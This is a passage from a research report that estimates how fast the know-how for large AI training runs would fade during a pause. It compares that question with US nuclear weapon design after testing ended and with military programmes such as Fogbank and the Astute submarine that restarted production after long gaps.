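On average, teams lost about as much skill as individuals, but their results depended on what they did first when they returned. Ten teams began with a team mission and scored 93 points less than at the end of training, a drop of 45 per cent. In the other 17 teams, each member first did a 10-minute mission alone, and the teams then scored 35 points less, a drop of 15 per cent. Practising alone probably helped because it reminded each student of the other two jobs. Within two more sessions, both individuals and teams scored higher on average than before the break.

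Arthur and colleagues hadn't set out to test the order of the missions, and the students had no contact outside the laboratory. An engineering team that has worked together for years has more to lose and probably forgets more slowly. Still, other research suggests that teams lose something their members don't lose individually. Arthur and colleagues describe experiments by Nancy Cooke's group in which three-person drone crews coordinated less well after breaks of up to ten weeks. Differences in how the members interacted explained more of the decline in team performance than differences in individual ability, but the crews soon recovered their coordination.

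### What carries over to AI

A factory builds the same plane repeatedly, but an AI developer has no reason to train the same model twice, because it can copy the finished one at almost no cost. Each frontier run is therefore close to a new product, often with more chips, different data and a changed design. Benkard treats the 70 per cent carry-over between versions of the L-1011 as an upper limit for carry-over between different aircraft, and that figure may also be too high for successive frontier models. A restart after a pause could be easier in this respect if the developer began by repeating its last model on similar chips, because its old records would describe that work.

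Labour per unit is also a poor measure of progress in AI. GPT-4.5 was a bigger job than GPT-4, so the fact that OpenAI credited more people with its main training run doesn't mean the company's engineers had become less skilled. The quality of the result might be a better measure. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examined 2,732 improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a car maker and found that forgetting eroded the gains in quality.

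AI training may be more like chemical processing or chipmaking than like building aircraft. Benkard explains that in those industries most learning comes from engineers who fine-tune the process, whereas aircraft workers mainly get faster by repeating a task. An AI developer can store settings and training software in files, so it should keep more of its know-how through a halt than Lockheed did. The files would still need upkeep, because training software is written for particular chips and depends on other programs. After ten years, engineers might have to adapt much of it before it would run.

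Learning curves are therefore more useful for thinking about teamwork and tooling in AI than for predicting the cost of a run. A newly re-formed team might not know whose diagnosis to trust when the loss jumps, or who can fix a network fault. Based on the oil-rig experiment, a cheap precaution might be to have each engineer take a small model through every stage alone before the team attempts a large run.

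Multiplying these company rates by the individual rates would count employees' forgetting twice, because the company rates already include it. The formula also can't give the restart time after a pause of ten or twenty years, because it predicts that almost no experience would remain. A better guide is the roughly one and a half to three years that new companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot needed to approach the frontier, though after such a long pause there might be few experienced people left to hire.

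## What happened to nuclear weapon design skills after testing stopped?

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon on 23 September 1992, according to The New York Times (2025). American designers had learned their trade from about 1,000 tests, but their successors have had to learn without any. The end of testing may be the closest precedent for a halt to large AI training runs, because a small group of specialists lost the expensive full-scale experiments they relied on.

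In 1995 two sociologists suggested that, after a long enough gap, a country might have to reinvent nuclear weapons. The United States hasn't come close, largely because it kept funding its weapon laboratories. But most of the people who designed weapons and saw them tested have probably retired, and nobody can fully check how good their successors are.

### The case for uninvention

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, of the University of Edinburgh, disputed the common claim that nuclear weapons can't be uninvented because the physics is in textbooks. Their article is reprinted almost unchanged in MacKenzie (1996), *Knowing Machines*. They accepted that the physics would survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but argued that designing a weapon also takes judgement, which designers gain by working with experienced colleagues and comparing their predictions with test results. This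 judgement is tacit knowledge, so it fades without practice and is lost if nobody learns it from the people who have it. Recreating it may be no easier than creating it was. After a gap of perhaps two generations, even a country with detailed records might therefore have to reinvent the weapon. That gap is a rough guess, presumably long enough for the last designers and the people they trained to die.

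Part of the evidence comes from interviews with nearly 50 current and retired members of the weapon laboratories. By the time of the interviews, designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said these left out some of the physics. They regarded a prediction as pretty good if the test result came within 25 per cent of it. One designer had tried to put everything into a secret textbook and failed. A newcomer with a suitable physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained.

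Many of these people opposed a ban on testing, which gave them a reason to stress judgement. But MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists denied that judgement was important, though the specialists might have gained from saying that the programs were enough.

The rest of the evidence is historical. MacKenzie and Spinardi recall in their newspaper essay, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. Countries that tried later also found the work hard, even those with inside information.

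| Country | Start | First test | Years | Help with design from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A spy's detailed description, but no contact with the designers |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | More than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No significant contact with earlier designers |
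| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Very little, despite Soviet help with other nuclear work |

The Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy the American bomb and ended up repeating much of the original work. When Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design effort, asked for 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Britain's first plans, in 1944, assumed an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 its programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon itself.

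The times in the table are weak evidence about design skill, as MacKenzie and Spinardi admit, because each country also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material, and some tried harder than others. Britain was the only latecomer in the table with veterans of an earlier design team, yet it took longer than the Soviet Union. All the foreign programmes seem to have succeeded on their first test. The clearest failures were at Livermore, the second American design laboratory. It could read everything Los Alamos had written, but its first two tests failed, partly because it had deliberately tried something different. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb made that step faster than it had.

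MacKenzie and Spinardi also caution that a country starting again would know that the task was possible, could draw on related skills in other industries, and might settle for a cruder weapon. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's 2013 article in the CIA's journal, reaches a more modest conclusion. A country without the tacit knowledge would probably fail more often at first, spend more and take longer, but the lack of it would be unlikely to stop a determined programme. The historical record supports Dennis's conclusion better than it supports uninvention.

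### Did judgement fade within five years?

The best-known estimate of how fast designers' judgement fades comes from Livermore. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, wrote that this judgement could fade in as little as three to five years without tests, citing the voluntary US testing moratorium of 1958–61. All three held senior posts at the laboratory, and they wrote as Congress was taking a growing interest in tighter limits on testing. They openly argued for continued tests and asked Congress to support more of them.

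The moratorium lasted only about three years, so it can't show what happens after five. People who remembered it told MacKenzie and Spinardi that staff came to rely on and trust computer programs more, especially after some senior people left. After the moratorium, a test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons, which raised doubts about many of the weapons. This sounds more like overconfidence than forgetting, because the designers could still do their calculations but, without tests, couldn't find out when they were wrong.

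The career of John Richter, one of Los Alamos's leading designers, also suggests that the skills survived the three-year moratorium. Richter joined the laboratory in 1958, just before the moratorium began, and learned by following one or two experienced designers around. In 1962, aged 29, he went to the Nevada test site for the first time to test a weapon, and it worked, according to *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How*, a Wall Street Journal article by Fialka from about 2000. This is only one case, and Richter had veterans to learn from, but the halt evidently didn't stop the laboratory from training a capable designer.

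Miller and colleagues had better evidence that tests were useful. A third of the weapon designs that had entered service since 1958 later needed nuclear tests to resolve problems, and in three-quarters of those cases a test had revealed the problem. Designers fixed most other faults without a test, which Miller and colleagues credit to the designers' years of testing experience. But two recently manufactured weapons had performed worse than experienced designers predicted, and the designers still couldn't explain why. Miller and colleagues saw this as a warning about successors who had never tested a weapon. It also means some of the judgement they feared losing had never been very reliable.

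### How many test-experienced designers were left?

| Date | Number | Whom the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 1976 | 80 | Good designers, at the peak |
| Late 1980s | 50–70 | Good designers, according to two different interviewees |
| 1995 | "A few dozen" | Fully experienced designers |
| About 2000 | 50 | People who knew how to make a weapon and remembered the tests |
| Between 2007 and early 2013 | Low to mid-teens | Government scientists with testing experience |

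The first three figures come from MacKenzie and Spinardi, and the fourth from Fialka. The last comes from Thomas D'Agostino, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of US warheads. Brannen's *Nuke Expert Pool Shrinking* reported that all the remaining scientists would retire within about five years. There doesn't seem to be a more recent public count.

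The definitions vary, and the figure for 2000 is hard to square with the one for 1995, so only the general direction is reliable. Even so, a rough rate of loss is useful. If 50 people became 13 over a period of t years, then

yearly loss = 1 − (13 / 50)^(1/t)

That is a loss of 18 per cent a year if D'Agostino was speaking in 2007, or 10 per cent if he was speaking in early 2013. The loss was fast partly because the group was old. Around 2000, half of the Los Alamos designers with test experience were in their mid-fifties. John Pedicini, one of the youngest designers there, was 43 and would now be almost 70. Brannen's forecast that they would all soon retire was therefore probably about right, although a few retired designers may still give advice.

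Fialka reports that for several years after 1992 the laboratories made little effort to recruit new designers or record what the old ones knew. Many existing records were incomplete because designers working to a deadline had made changes without writing them down or updating the drawings. Los Alamos then set up a three-year course called TITANS, which admitted about a dozen people with doctorates every two years. Richter came out of retirement to lecture and write a textbook. The students had to work out why Richter's old fixes had worked and express the reasons as equations, though Richter doubted that a computer program could ever contain all the secrets.

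At that rate, the course could have trained 50 people in about eight years, but it couldn't give them the experience of being proved wrong by a test. One designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied weapon scientists from the 1980s onwards, that perhaps one proposal in 20 got a place on the test schedule, and that some colleagues were in tears at the reaction to theirs. Senior designers criticised the ideas first, and then a test showed whether the design worked, regardless of anyone's reputation. Newcomers can still get that criticism under a test ban, but they can't have their designs tested.

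Some of the decline after 1992 might have happened even if the tests had continued. *Structure, not scientists to blame for Los Alamos failings (2011)*, a news report on an article by Gusterson, describes the lowest morale in the laboratory's history and a weakened ability to look after the weapons. Gusterson blamed government policy and poor management.

### Why the know-how did not vanish

When tests ended, the government started a programme called stockpile stewardship to maintain confidence in the weapons by other means. It gave the laboratories several billion dollars a year for supercomputers, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and studies of ageing weapons. In return, the laboratories must certify every year that the weapons would still work.

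The anthropologist Laura McNamara spent six years at Los Alamos, starting in 1997. Staff joked that they were relics or dinosaurs, and one senior engineer worried that younger colleagues might not be able to carry out a test if the government ordered one. Yet McNamara's *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006) concluded that the weapon programmes were "remarkably healthy" nearly 15 years after the last test. Congress was even considering a new warhead that the laboratories planned to certify without testing. Sandia, another weapon laboratory, issued the paper, so this assessment comes from inside the weapon programmes.

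One reason is that the know-how never depended only on a few dozen designers. Dennis notes that the people who made the parts and assembled the weapons also had tacit knowledge. Stewardship also gave several thousand physicists, engineers, statisticians and other specialists new kinds of work, and McNamara describes them developing new ways to judge weapons they couldn't test. Weapon knowledge therefore seems to have changed after 1992 rather than disappeared.

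It is much harder to tell whether the new knowledge is as good as the old, because the country has stopped doing full tests, which would be the best check. When Los Alamos gathered 22 leading current and retired staff in 1993, one warned that there would be "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons", especially their own designs. The yearly certificates are therefore better evidence of the laboratories' confidence than of their skill. In the Los Alamos Daily Post's *How Is The U.S. Modernizing The Nuclear Tip Of The Spear?* (2026), Livermore's director, Kim Budil, acknowledged that powerful computer models could make future designers overconfident. Scheber (2025), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, called for more experiments so that inexperienced designers could develop judgement.

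The US weapon complex is clearly still active. The New York Times reported that it employed 65,500 people and that Los Alamos had grown by half since 2018, to nearly 18,000. Hoagland told the Senate in 2025 that the NNSA expected to produce its first B61-13, a new version of an existing bomb, almost a year early. The agency was using production lines that were already running, so this is weak evidence about whether it could design a weapon from scratch. Manufacturing skills are a separate case, because production of some items, such as plutonium pits and the secret material Fogbank, did stop.

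Indirect evidence also suggests that the old test results are still valuable. *Experts* (Losey 2025), a Defense News article, reports that specialists opposed new American tests because other countries would then test too and could catch up in nuclear knowledge. That argument makes sense only if the United States is still ahead, more than 30 years after its last test.

### What it would take to lose a weapon for good

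The American laboratories gave up full tests and kept nearly everything else. That matters because a nuclear weapon programme, as Ritchie (2023) describes it in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, is a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. A country has to keep spending money and effort to maintain it. Making disarmament hard to reverse means dismantling all four parts, so the loss of tacit knowledge helps but is not enough on its own.

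Even then, Ritchie sees no way to guarantee that a country could never rebuild, because one that was determined enough to accept the time and cost could probably do it. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree. Rearmament would be easy if a country destroyed its warheads but kept their parts, and much harder if it also closed its factories. MacKenzie and Spinardi reached a similar view. They compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which would slow a country that tried to rearm and might give others time to notice.

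A country can also give up a technology without forgetting it. An essay on Common Dreams gives the example of Project Orion, a plan to drive a rocket with a series of nuclear explosions, in which people lost interest. Ritchie's distinction between a country's capacity to rearm and its intention to do so covers such cases. The number of people who could restart a technology matters much less if they don't want to.

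### How closely this matches a halt to AI training

A ban on large training runs would resemble the test ban in several ways. Engineers could no longer do full-scale runs, but they could keep their records and finished models and, depending on the rules, run small experiments. The groups with the most relevant experience are similar in size. There were perhaps 50 to 80 weapon designers before testing ended, and there are an estimated 50 to 300 run leads today. Both groups learn largely by working with people who have done the job before.

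The 1958–61 moratorium suggests a danger that counting experts would not reveal. During an AI pause, engineers might develop elaborate theories of how large models behave without being able to check them at full size. Newcomers would probably trust those theories most, and there would be fewer veterans to object. The K2 Team's trials of different batch sizes gave mixed results even when a full run was about to start, so it would be unwise to rely much on predictions that nobody had tested for ten years.

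Other differences make AI skills look easier to keep. A small training run still involves training a model, whereas a weapon experiment without a nuclear explosion leaves out the most important part. Feedback would also come quickly after a restart, because engineers can watch the loss at every step and return to a checkpoint when something goes wrong. A weapon designer might have waited years for a single test, which destroyed the device and many of the instruments. Much of the knowledge needed to train AI is also public, while weapon design is secret and depends on a few institutions.

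Money is the biggest reason AI expertise might fade faster than weapons expertise did. The United States still wanted its weapons, so it spent billions of dollars a year to keep people who understood them. During a pause, AI companies could still sell their existing models, so they would have a reason to keep engineers who run chips and software, but less reason to keep people ready for a large training run that might not be legal for decades. Unless governments or companies paid for that readiness, the years just after 1992, when the weapons laboratories did little to recruit or to record what they knew, might be a better guide than the stewardship programme that followed.

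The American case is therefore good reason to doubt that a well-funded profession would lose its know-how within 30 years just because its largest experiments had stopped. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen to a profession without funding. It also doesn't show how long a restart would take after a long halt, because the only American restart came after about three years, when most of the people who had run the earlier tests were still there.

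## How long does it take to rebuild an industry after decades without production?

Several military programmes have had to restart after roughly 10 to 20 years without production. The quickest restart took about three years and the slowest about 13. Unlike the American test ban, some of these cases show how long a restart takes once most of the experienced people have gone, at least for factories and shipyards. Lost skill was rarely the only problem, since managers also had to build new plants, replace parts that nobody made any more and rescue projects with unrealistic schedules.

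The evidence on warheads comes mostly from *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the federal audit office. The main source on submarines is *Learning from Experience* (2011), prepared for Britain's Ministry of Defence by RAND, an American research organisation. For aircraft, *Reconstituting a Production Capability* (Birkler, 1993) reviewed production lines that manufacturers had closed and later reopened.

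| Programme | Gap | What had been lost | Restart time | Extra cost | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank, a US warhead material | Up to 19 years | The factory, nearly all the experienced staff and most process records | About 8 years (2000–2008) | $69 million | Warhead refurbishment finished in 2018 |
| W87, a refurbished US warhead | About 10 years | Trained technicians and factories in working order | Finished in 2005, after delays of about 2 years | Over $300 million | Finished |
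| Astute, a British nuclear submarine | Almost 20 years between designs | Designers, suppliers, about 10,000 shipyard jobs and government expertise | 13 years from contract to service (1997–2010), including almost 5 years of delay | £1.35 billion, or 53% | First boat in service since 2010 |
| Stinger, a US anti-aircraft missile | About 18 years without a US order | Electronic parts and many of the people who knew the work | About 4 years allowed for the first new order (2022–2026) | No figure for the restart alone | In production, with orders through 2031 |
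| C-5, a US cargo aircraft | More than 10 years | A running production line | About 3 years, the average for large aircraft | One-off labour equal to 11% of the original programme's | Second production run long finished |

The restart times measure different things. A new submarine takes many years even when nothing goes wrong, so Astute's delay is a better measure of the effect of the production gap than the full 13 years. The Stinger figure covers a whole order, and the first missiles would have been finished sooner.

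### Fogbank: when following the records was not enough

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. Y-12, a government plant in Tennessee, made it in the 1980s, and the government later stopped production and dismantled the factory there. In 2000 NNSA, the agency in charge of US warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines, and needed a new supply of Fogbank.

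NNSA knew this would be one of the riskiest parts of the job. According to GAO, the agency had few records of how the plant had made Fogbank, and almost everyone who knew had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant for test batches survived. The agency planned to open a new factory in March 2005, leaving about two years to relearn the process. Until then, staff would practise in the pilot plant, and the agency would consider a material that was easier to make as a fallback.

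Engineers worked out the production process for Fogbank from historical records, but the new material was unusable because it was purer than the old. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on an article from Los Alamos, explains that the original had contained an essential impurity. The old process happened to leave enough of it in the material, so nobody had recorded that it mattered. The engineers had to discover the difference and then change the process until the new material contained as much of the impurity as the old.

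The original staff may not have known this either, so it wasn't tacit knowledge in the usual sense. A retired worker could have described every step correctly and still left out the fact that mattered. But someone who had handled the old material for years might have noticed sooner that the new batches were different.

In a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied the usual story that it had forgotten the recipe. It said anyone starting to produce a complex material should expect such problems, though it accepted that retirements had made the work harder. The disagreement is partly about what counts as forgetting, because NNSA had a written process but in March 2007 still couldn't use it to make material that worked.

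However, lost knowledge explains less of the delay than the story suggests. The new factory opened about a year late, and GAO points out that this matches the delay to the first refurbished warhead, which NNSA finished in September 2008 instead of September 2007. Successful production of Fogbank began in spring 2008, about two years after the factory opened, so relearning the process there took roughly as long as NNSA had originally allowed.

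The factory was late for more ordinary reasons. Its schedule had no spare time, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. Late in the project, NNSA also told the contractor to follow stricter safety rules, which meant installing equipment that could survive earthquakes and bad weather. The manager of the warhead programme had no authority over the construction project and couldn't settle the dispute about the rules. Lack of practice contributed too, since Y-12 hadn't built a new manufacturing plant for 30 years.

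NNSA also wasted some of the time it had. It moved money away from the pilot plant in 2003, then paid for more work there in 2004, when staff found that certain techniques greatly affected product quality. It had dropped the fallback material in 2000, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. In its review of the W87 programme, the agency had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

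As another rough measure, less than a third of the $69 million in extra spending went directly on making the old process work. NNSA spent $22 million on fixing Fogbank production and $23 million on the fallback material, which it returned to in 2007. The other $24 million kept the warhead assembly plant on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice while they had nothing to assemble.

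### Astute: a new submarine after almost 20 years

Britain signed the contract for its Astute submarines in March 1997, almost 20 years after designing the previous class, Vanguard. Orders had fallen after the Cold War, and the shipyard at Barrow, in north-west England, had cut its workforce from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. The yard built surface ships to fill the gap, which kept some people employed, but RAND found that this work prepared them poorly for building a nuclear submarine. The surface ships also took designers away from Astute once it began.

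The yard's owner had foreseen part of the problem, and its bid allowed for higher costs from suppliers that hadn't made submarine equipment in many years. The Ministry of Defence preferred a cheaper bid from GEC Marconi, which had little or no experience of British submarines and bought the yard during the competition. In the negotiations that followed, the allowance for unexpected problems shrank from £451 million to £133 million.

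The gap affected design work first. Many of the people who had designed Vanguard had retired or changed careers, and GEC Marconi based its team near London, far from those still at Barrow. The plan was to reuse many parts from older submarines, but much of that equipment was no longer sold because its suppliers had left the business. Finding and approving new suppliers took more time.

Switching to three-dimensional design software for Astute made matters worse. The ministry had expected it to save a great deal of labour, but it ended up raising the cost. Hundreds of draughtsmen had drawn the earlier submarines in two dimensions, with wooden mock-ups to show where the pipes and cables would go. The new software needed extensive adaptation before anyone could design a submarine with it, and few people in Britain had used anything similar, so even designers who remembered the old job had to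 learn new tools.

The yard started building when very little of the design was complete. The contract paid for measurable progress, such as the volume of pipe installed, so workers fitted pipes and cables early and later had to rip some of them out. Barrow's craftsmen were used to working from drawings with little detail and using their experience to decide how to build each part. The detailed drawings that arrived later specified the steps, and caused confusion because some of the steps conflicted with how the yard had always worked.

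Problems continued into testing. Barrow hadn't tested a nuclear submarine for about ten years, and hadn't tested the first of a new class for about 17 years. In September 2007, three months after the yard launched Astute, an oil pump failed and damaged two of the boat's turbine generators. Dockyard staff in Plymouth had relevant experience from maintaining the navy's existing submarines, but they worked for a different company and weren't on the test team.

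The government had also lost expertise. It had handed responsibility for the design to the contractor and reduced its staff at the yard from 50 to four. Without a proper master plan, nobody could tell how far behind the work was. The extent of the problems became clear only in August 2002, more than five years after the contract, when the programme was already over three years late.

In 2003 the ministry turned to Electric Boat, an American company that had kept designing and building nuclear submarines. About 100 of its designers and managers joined the work, roughly a dozen at Barrow and the rest from the United States over a secure data link. They set up the design software, produced detailed drawings and helped write the missing master plan. They also taught the yard's workers to stand hull sections upright and fit them out before joining them. Eventually an Electric Boat employee took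 charge of the whole Astute project at Barrow.

Electric Boat's help seems to have worked. Astute was more than three years behind schedule in 2002 and 57 months behind in 2009, so it lost less than two more years in the seven years after the discovery. Electric Boat was responsible for only part of the improvement, because the ministry also renegotiated the contract and sent more of its own staff back to the yard.

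Britain could buy this help because another country had kept building submarines. If every country paused large AI training runs, no company would have staff fresh from the latest project, as Electric Boat did. If only some countries paused, they could probably catch up much faster, provided the countries that had continued were willing to help.

### Stinger: bringing back the retired staff

The Stinger is a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. In 2022, when the United States was sending large numbers of them to Ukraine, its Defense Department hadn't bought any for about 18 years. Janes (2022) reported that some components were no longer sold and that the manufacturer, Raytheon, would have to redesign some of the missile's electronics.

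To replace the missing skills, Raytheon called in retired engineers to teach its current employees, using blueprints from the late 1970s, according to Defense One's *Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production* (2023). Some of the retirees were in their 70s, and the company also recovered equipment that had gone unused for years, according to AVweb's *Seniors Guide New Missile Production For Ukraine*. It's hard to say how much time this saved, but it suggests that some of the original staff can still return to teach after a 20-year gap, though not after a 50-year one.

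Stinger production had never stopped completely, though. Raytheon was still making missiles for a foreign customer in 2022. Its motor supplier, now owned by L3Harris, had also kept making motors. L3Harris (2024) reports that its Camden plant made about 9,000 flight motors and 2,000 launch motors for foreign orders and for extending the life of old missiles. The "20-year gap" in news reports was therefore a gap in American orders rather than in production.

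Defense Daily reported in 2022 that Raytheon should finish the new order by the end of June 2026. Army Recognition's *New US $580M Stinger order signals long-term commitment to allied air-defense resilience* (2025) reports that a further order, worth $578.6 million, extends production through 2031. The army is developing a replacement, but Janes reported in July 2026 that GAO had found risks in that programme too, so the Stinger may be needed for a good while yet.

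### How much of the delay was a shortage of skill?

The three cases had different problems, but weak demand was behind all of them. When orders stop, people leave, suppliers close and nobody pays to maintain the tools.

| Cause of delay | Fogbank | Astute | Stinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired or departed staff | Nearly everyone who knew the process | Many designers and engineers, in industry and government | A problem that retirees helped to solve |
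| Missing suppliers | Not a main cause | Much of the older equipment was unavailable | The main cause Raytheon gave |
| Lost tools or plant | The factory had gone | Unfamiliar design software | Old equipment had survived |
| New safety rules | Delayed the new factory | Not a main cause | No sign of this |
| Poor records | Few records, with the key fact missing | Old drawings left much to workers' experience | Old blueprints had survived |
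| Weak demand | The government ended production | Fewer orders after the Cold War | No US order for about 18 years |

Fogbank is the easiest case for separating relearning from the rest of the work. NNSA spent about two of the eight years getting the process to work in the new factory. Relearning therefore took about a quarter of the time, or somewhat more if the earlier practice in the pilot plant is included.

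Missing skills caused perhaps half of Astute's delay, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. RAND lists eight main reasons why the design went slowly. About half concern retirements, departing leaders, unfamiliar software and the long gap itself. The others concern how the government and the company organised the work, such as the separation of the design team from the yard. The cost figures don't give a clear split either. In 2007 the contract price rose by £580 million, over 40 per cent of the eventual overrun, because of inflation and mistaken assumptions about the yard's schedule. But inflation adds more to the price when a project is already late, so some of that increase was an indirect result of the lost skills.

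Nobody has published enough about the Stinger to estimate what share of the delay came from lost skills. Raytheon attributed the delay mainly to parts, and its use of retirees suggests that it could fill the skills gap fairly cheaply.

All of these estimates could be too high if poor management caused much of the delay. GAO attributed many of the W87's problems to weak management and unclear leadership, along with worn-out facilities and technicians who needed training. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly attributes the Fogbank delay mostly to poor planning. But people also learn management by practice, so an organisation that hasn't run a big project for 20 years is more likely to set an impossible schedule, as both NNSA and the British ministry did.

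### Restarts that went well

Some restarts have gone much more smoothly. Birkler collected data on seven aircraft and missile lines that manufacturers had shut and reopened, including the C-5, the B-1 bomber and the U-2 spy plane, and on several more that companies had only planned to restart. Large aircraft took about three years from the new contract to the first delivery. That is also the normal wait for the parts that take longest to make, so relearning doesn't seem to have caused the delay.

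The restarts also took much less labour than starting from nothing. The one-off work of setting up the line again took about 10 per cent of the labour it had taken originally. The first aircraft off the reopened line needed about half as much production labour and a fifth as much engineering as the first one ever built. Labour per aircraft then fell more slowly than it had the first time, which makes sense because the easiest savings had already been made.

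The companies told Birkler's team that nearly all of a factory's losses occur in the first year or two after it closes. This is only the opinion of people at a workshop, but it fits another of the review's findings, that models based only on the length of the break did not match the data. If it's right, it is another reason not to use the forgetting formula for long gaps.

These factories had important advantages. Lockheed kept making spare parts for the C-5 and maintaining the aircraft after the line closed, so it still had people who knew the product. In every case the original manufacturer was available and could hire trained workers from a healthy aircraft industry. Birkler warns that a restart might be much harder if a whole industry declined and a generation of skilled workers dispersed. That warning applies to a long AI pause, which would stop production at every company at once.

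### Are the difficult cases typical?

Fogbank and Astute probably went worse than the average restart, because troubled restarts are much better documented than easy ones. Auditors investigate programmes that run late, and journalists like stories about forgotten manufacturing processes. Birkler mentions in passing that manufacturers routinely close and reopen production lines for small munitions, but few people outside the industry would hear about those restarts.

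Some of the sources on these cases have an interest in how they are told. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* complains that others used the loss of Fogbank to argue for building new warheads, when the government only had to give Fogbank's production more attention. The group campaigns against nuclear weapons, so it has a reason to play the problem down. Scheber and Harvey's *Assessment of U.S. Readiness to Design, Develop and Produce Nuclear Warheads* (2015) calls for more investment in the weapon complex and stresses how far its skills have declined. The aircraft figures may be optimistic, because manufacturers supplied them and some of those companies hoped to win a restart contract.

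Selection can also make rebuilding look easier than it is. Governments restart only the programmes that look practical, so hopeless cases never produce a restart time. Some failures also look like successes. NNSA finished refurbishing the B61 bomb on schedule in 2008, so a list of late programmes would leave it out. But GAO found that the agency had tried and failed to make a substitute for one of the bomb's materials. It met the deadline only because it could salvage the original material from retired bombs, had lowered some of its aims and had to refurbish fewer than a third of the bombs originally planned. The cost per bomb almost doubled.

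Together, these biases probably make restarts look harder than they usually are. But the difficult cases should not be discounted very heavily, because in those cases the factory or the workforce was gone, and a pause of several decades would be more like them than like reopening an aircraft line.

### Is software easier to preserve than a factory?

Much of the trouble in these cases came from physical things. NNSA needed a new building, Raytheon needed parts that nobody sold, and Barrow needed suppliers. An AI developer's files are easier to preserve because exact copies cost very little.

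Exact copies would also partly protect against the Fogbank problem. If engineers ran the same software on the same data, they would repeat any lucky accidents without having to know about them. They could also compare the new model with the old one at every saved checkpoint to see where the two began to differ. The Fogbank engineers had only sparse written records and had to work out why the new material was different.

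This protection would weaken once engineers had to adapt the software to new chips. They might fix something that looked like a mistake but had been helping the model learn. MSDN Magazine (2016), a publication for programmers, used Fogbank to warn that software teams lose the reasons for old decisions when members leave. A frontier developer would also eventually want to build a better model than its last one, and an archive would help less with that.

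Good archives are not enough to restore an industry. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the plutonium cores, or pits, in American warheads until 1989, and it kept far better records than the Fogbank plant. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) reports that hundreds of boxes of reports, notebooks and procedures from Rocky Flats survive in a vault in Denver. Yet in 2008, according to Scheber and Harvey, two cabinet secretaries wrote that the United States could not produce a new nuclear warhead. The country lacked some of the working factories it needed.

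Whether AI's physical infrastructure survived a pause would depend on what the pause allowed. If companies could still run their existing models, the data centres and chipmakers would survive, and a restart would be more like the C-5's, with the surrounding industry intact. If a pause also closed chip factories or broke up the data centres, software archives would be of little use until somebody rebuilt those facilities, which could take longer than relearning how to train a model.

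Excluding construction time, the most comparable figure is probably the two years NNSA spent learning to make Fogbank correctly in its new factory. That is within the one and a half to three years that new AI companies needed to approach the frontier. This may be a coincidence, but in both cases capable people had incomplete instructions and had to learn the rest by trial and error.

### What makes a restart slow

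Restarts in these cases took from about three years for a large aircraft to eight for Fogbank and 13 for Astute. The difference seems to depend more on what the organisation had kept during the gap than on the gap's length, which was nearly 20 years for Fogbank, Astute and Stinger alike, by one measure or another.

Restarts were quick where the original company still existed, had kept some related work going and only had to make the same product again. They were slow where the plant was gone, suppliers had closed or the customer wanted a new design. The Astute submarine program had almost every disadvantage. Its lead contractor had never designed a submarine, and the government had too few experts to notice the problem.

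Preparation also helps. Birkler recommends storing the tools, filming the work and interviewing key staff before a line closes, which can cost less than disposing of the tools in the normal way. Companies rarely do this without being paid, because they may never benefit. According to Defense Daily, RAND estimated that closing the F-22 fighter line and later reopening it would cost between $225 million and $720 million, depending partly on the cost of preserving the tools, keeping the workforce and approving suppliers again. But in a study of the C-17 cargo aircraft, RAND noted that keeping the tools would make a restart cheaper but might be a poor investment if a restart was unlikely.

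None of these programmes had a gap much longer than 20 years. Raytheon could call people who had built the Stinger, and Britain could hire a company that was still building submarines. These cases are therefore weak evidence about a restart after 40 or 50 years, when hardly anyone who had done the work would be available to help.

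## How many AI experts would be left after ten, thirty or fifty years?

If 1,000 people could lead a large training run when a pause began, perhaps 630 of them would be available to help with a restart after ten years, and 220 after thirty. After fifty years there would be almost none. These figures assume that nobody new learns the work, and they come from a simple model with several uncertain inputs. The plausible range for the thirty-year estimate is about 30 to more than 400 people.

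The model follows one group of people, which demographers call a cohort, and multiplies its size by four shares:

experts left after t years = N × A × W × R × K

- **N** is the number of experts at the start.
- **A** is the share still alive.
- **W** is the share of those survivors still of working age.
- **R** is the share of those who are reachable, meaning that they still do related work or would come back to it.
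- **K** is the share of their skill that they have kept.

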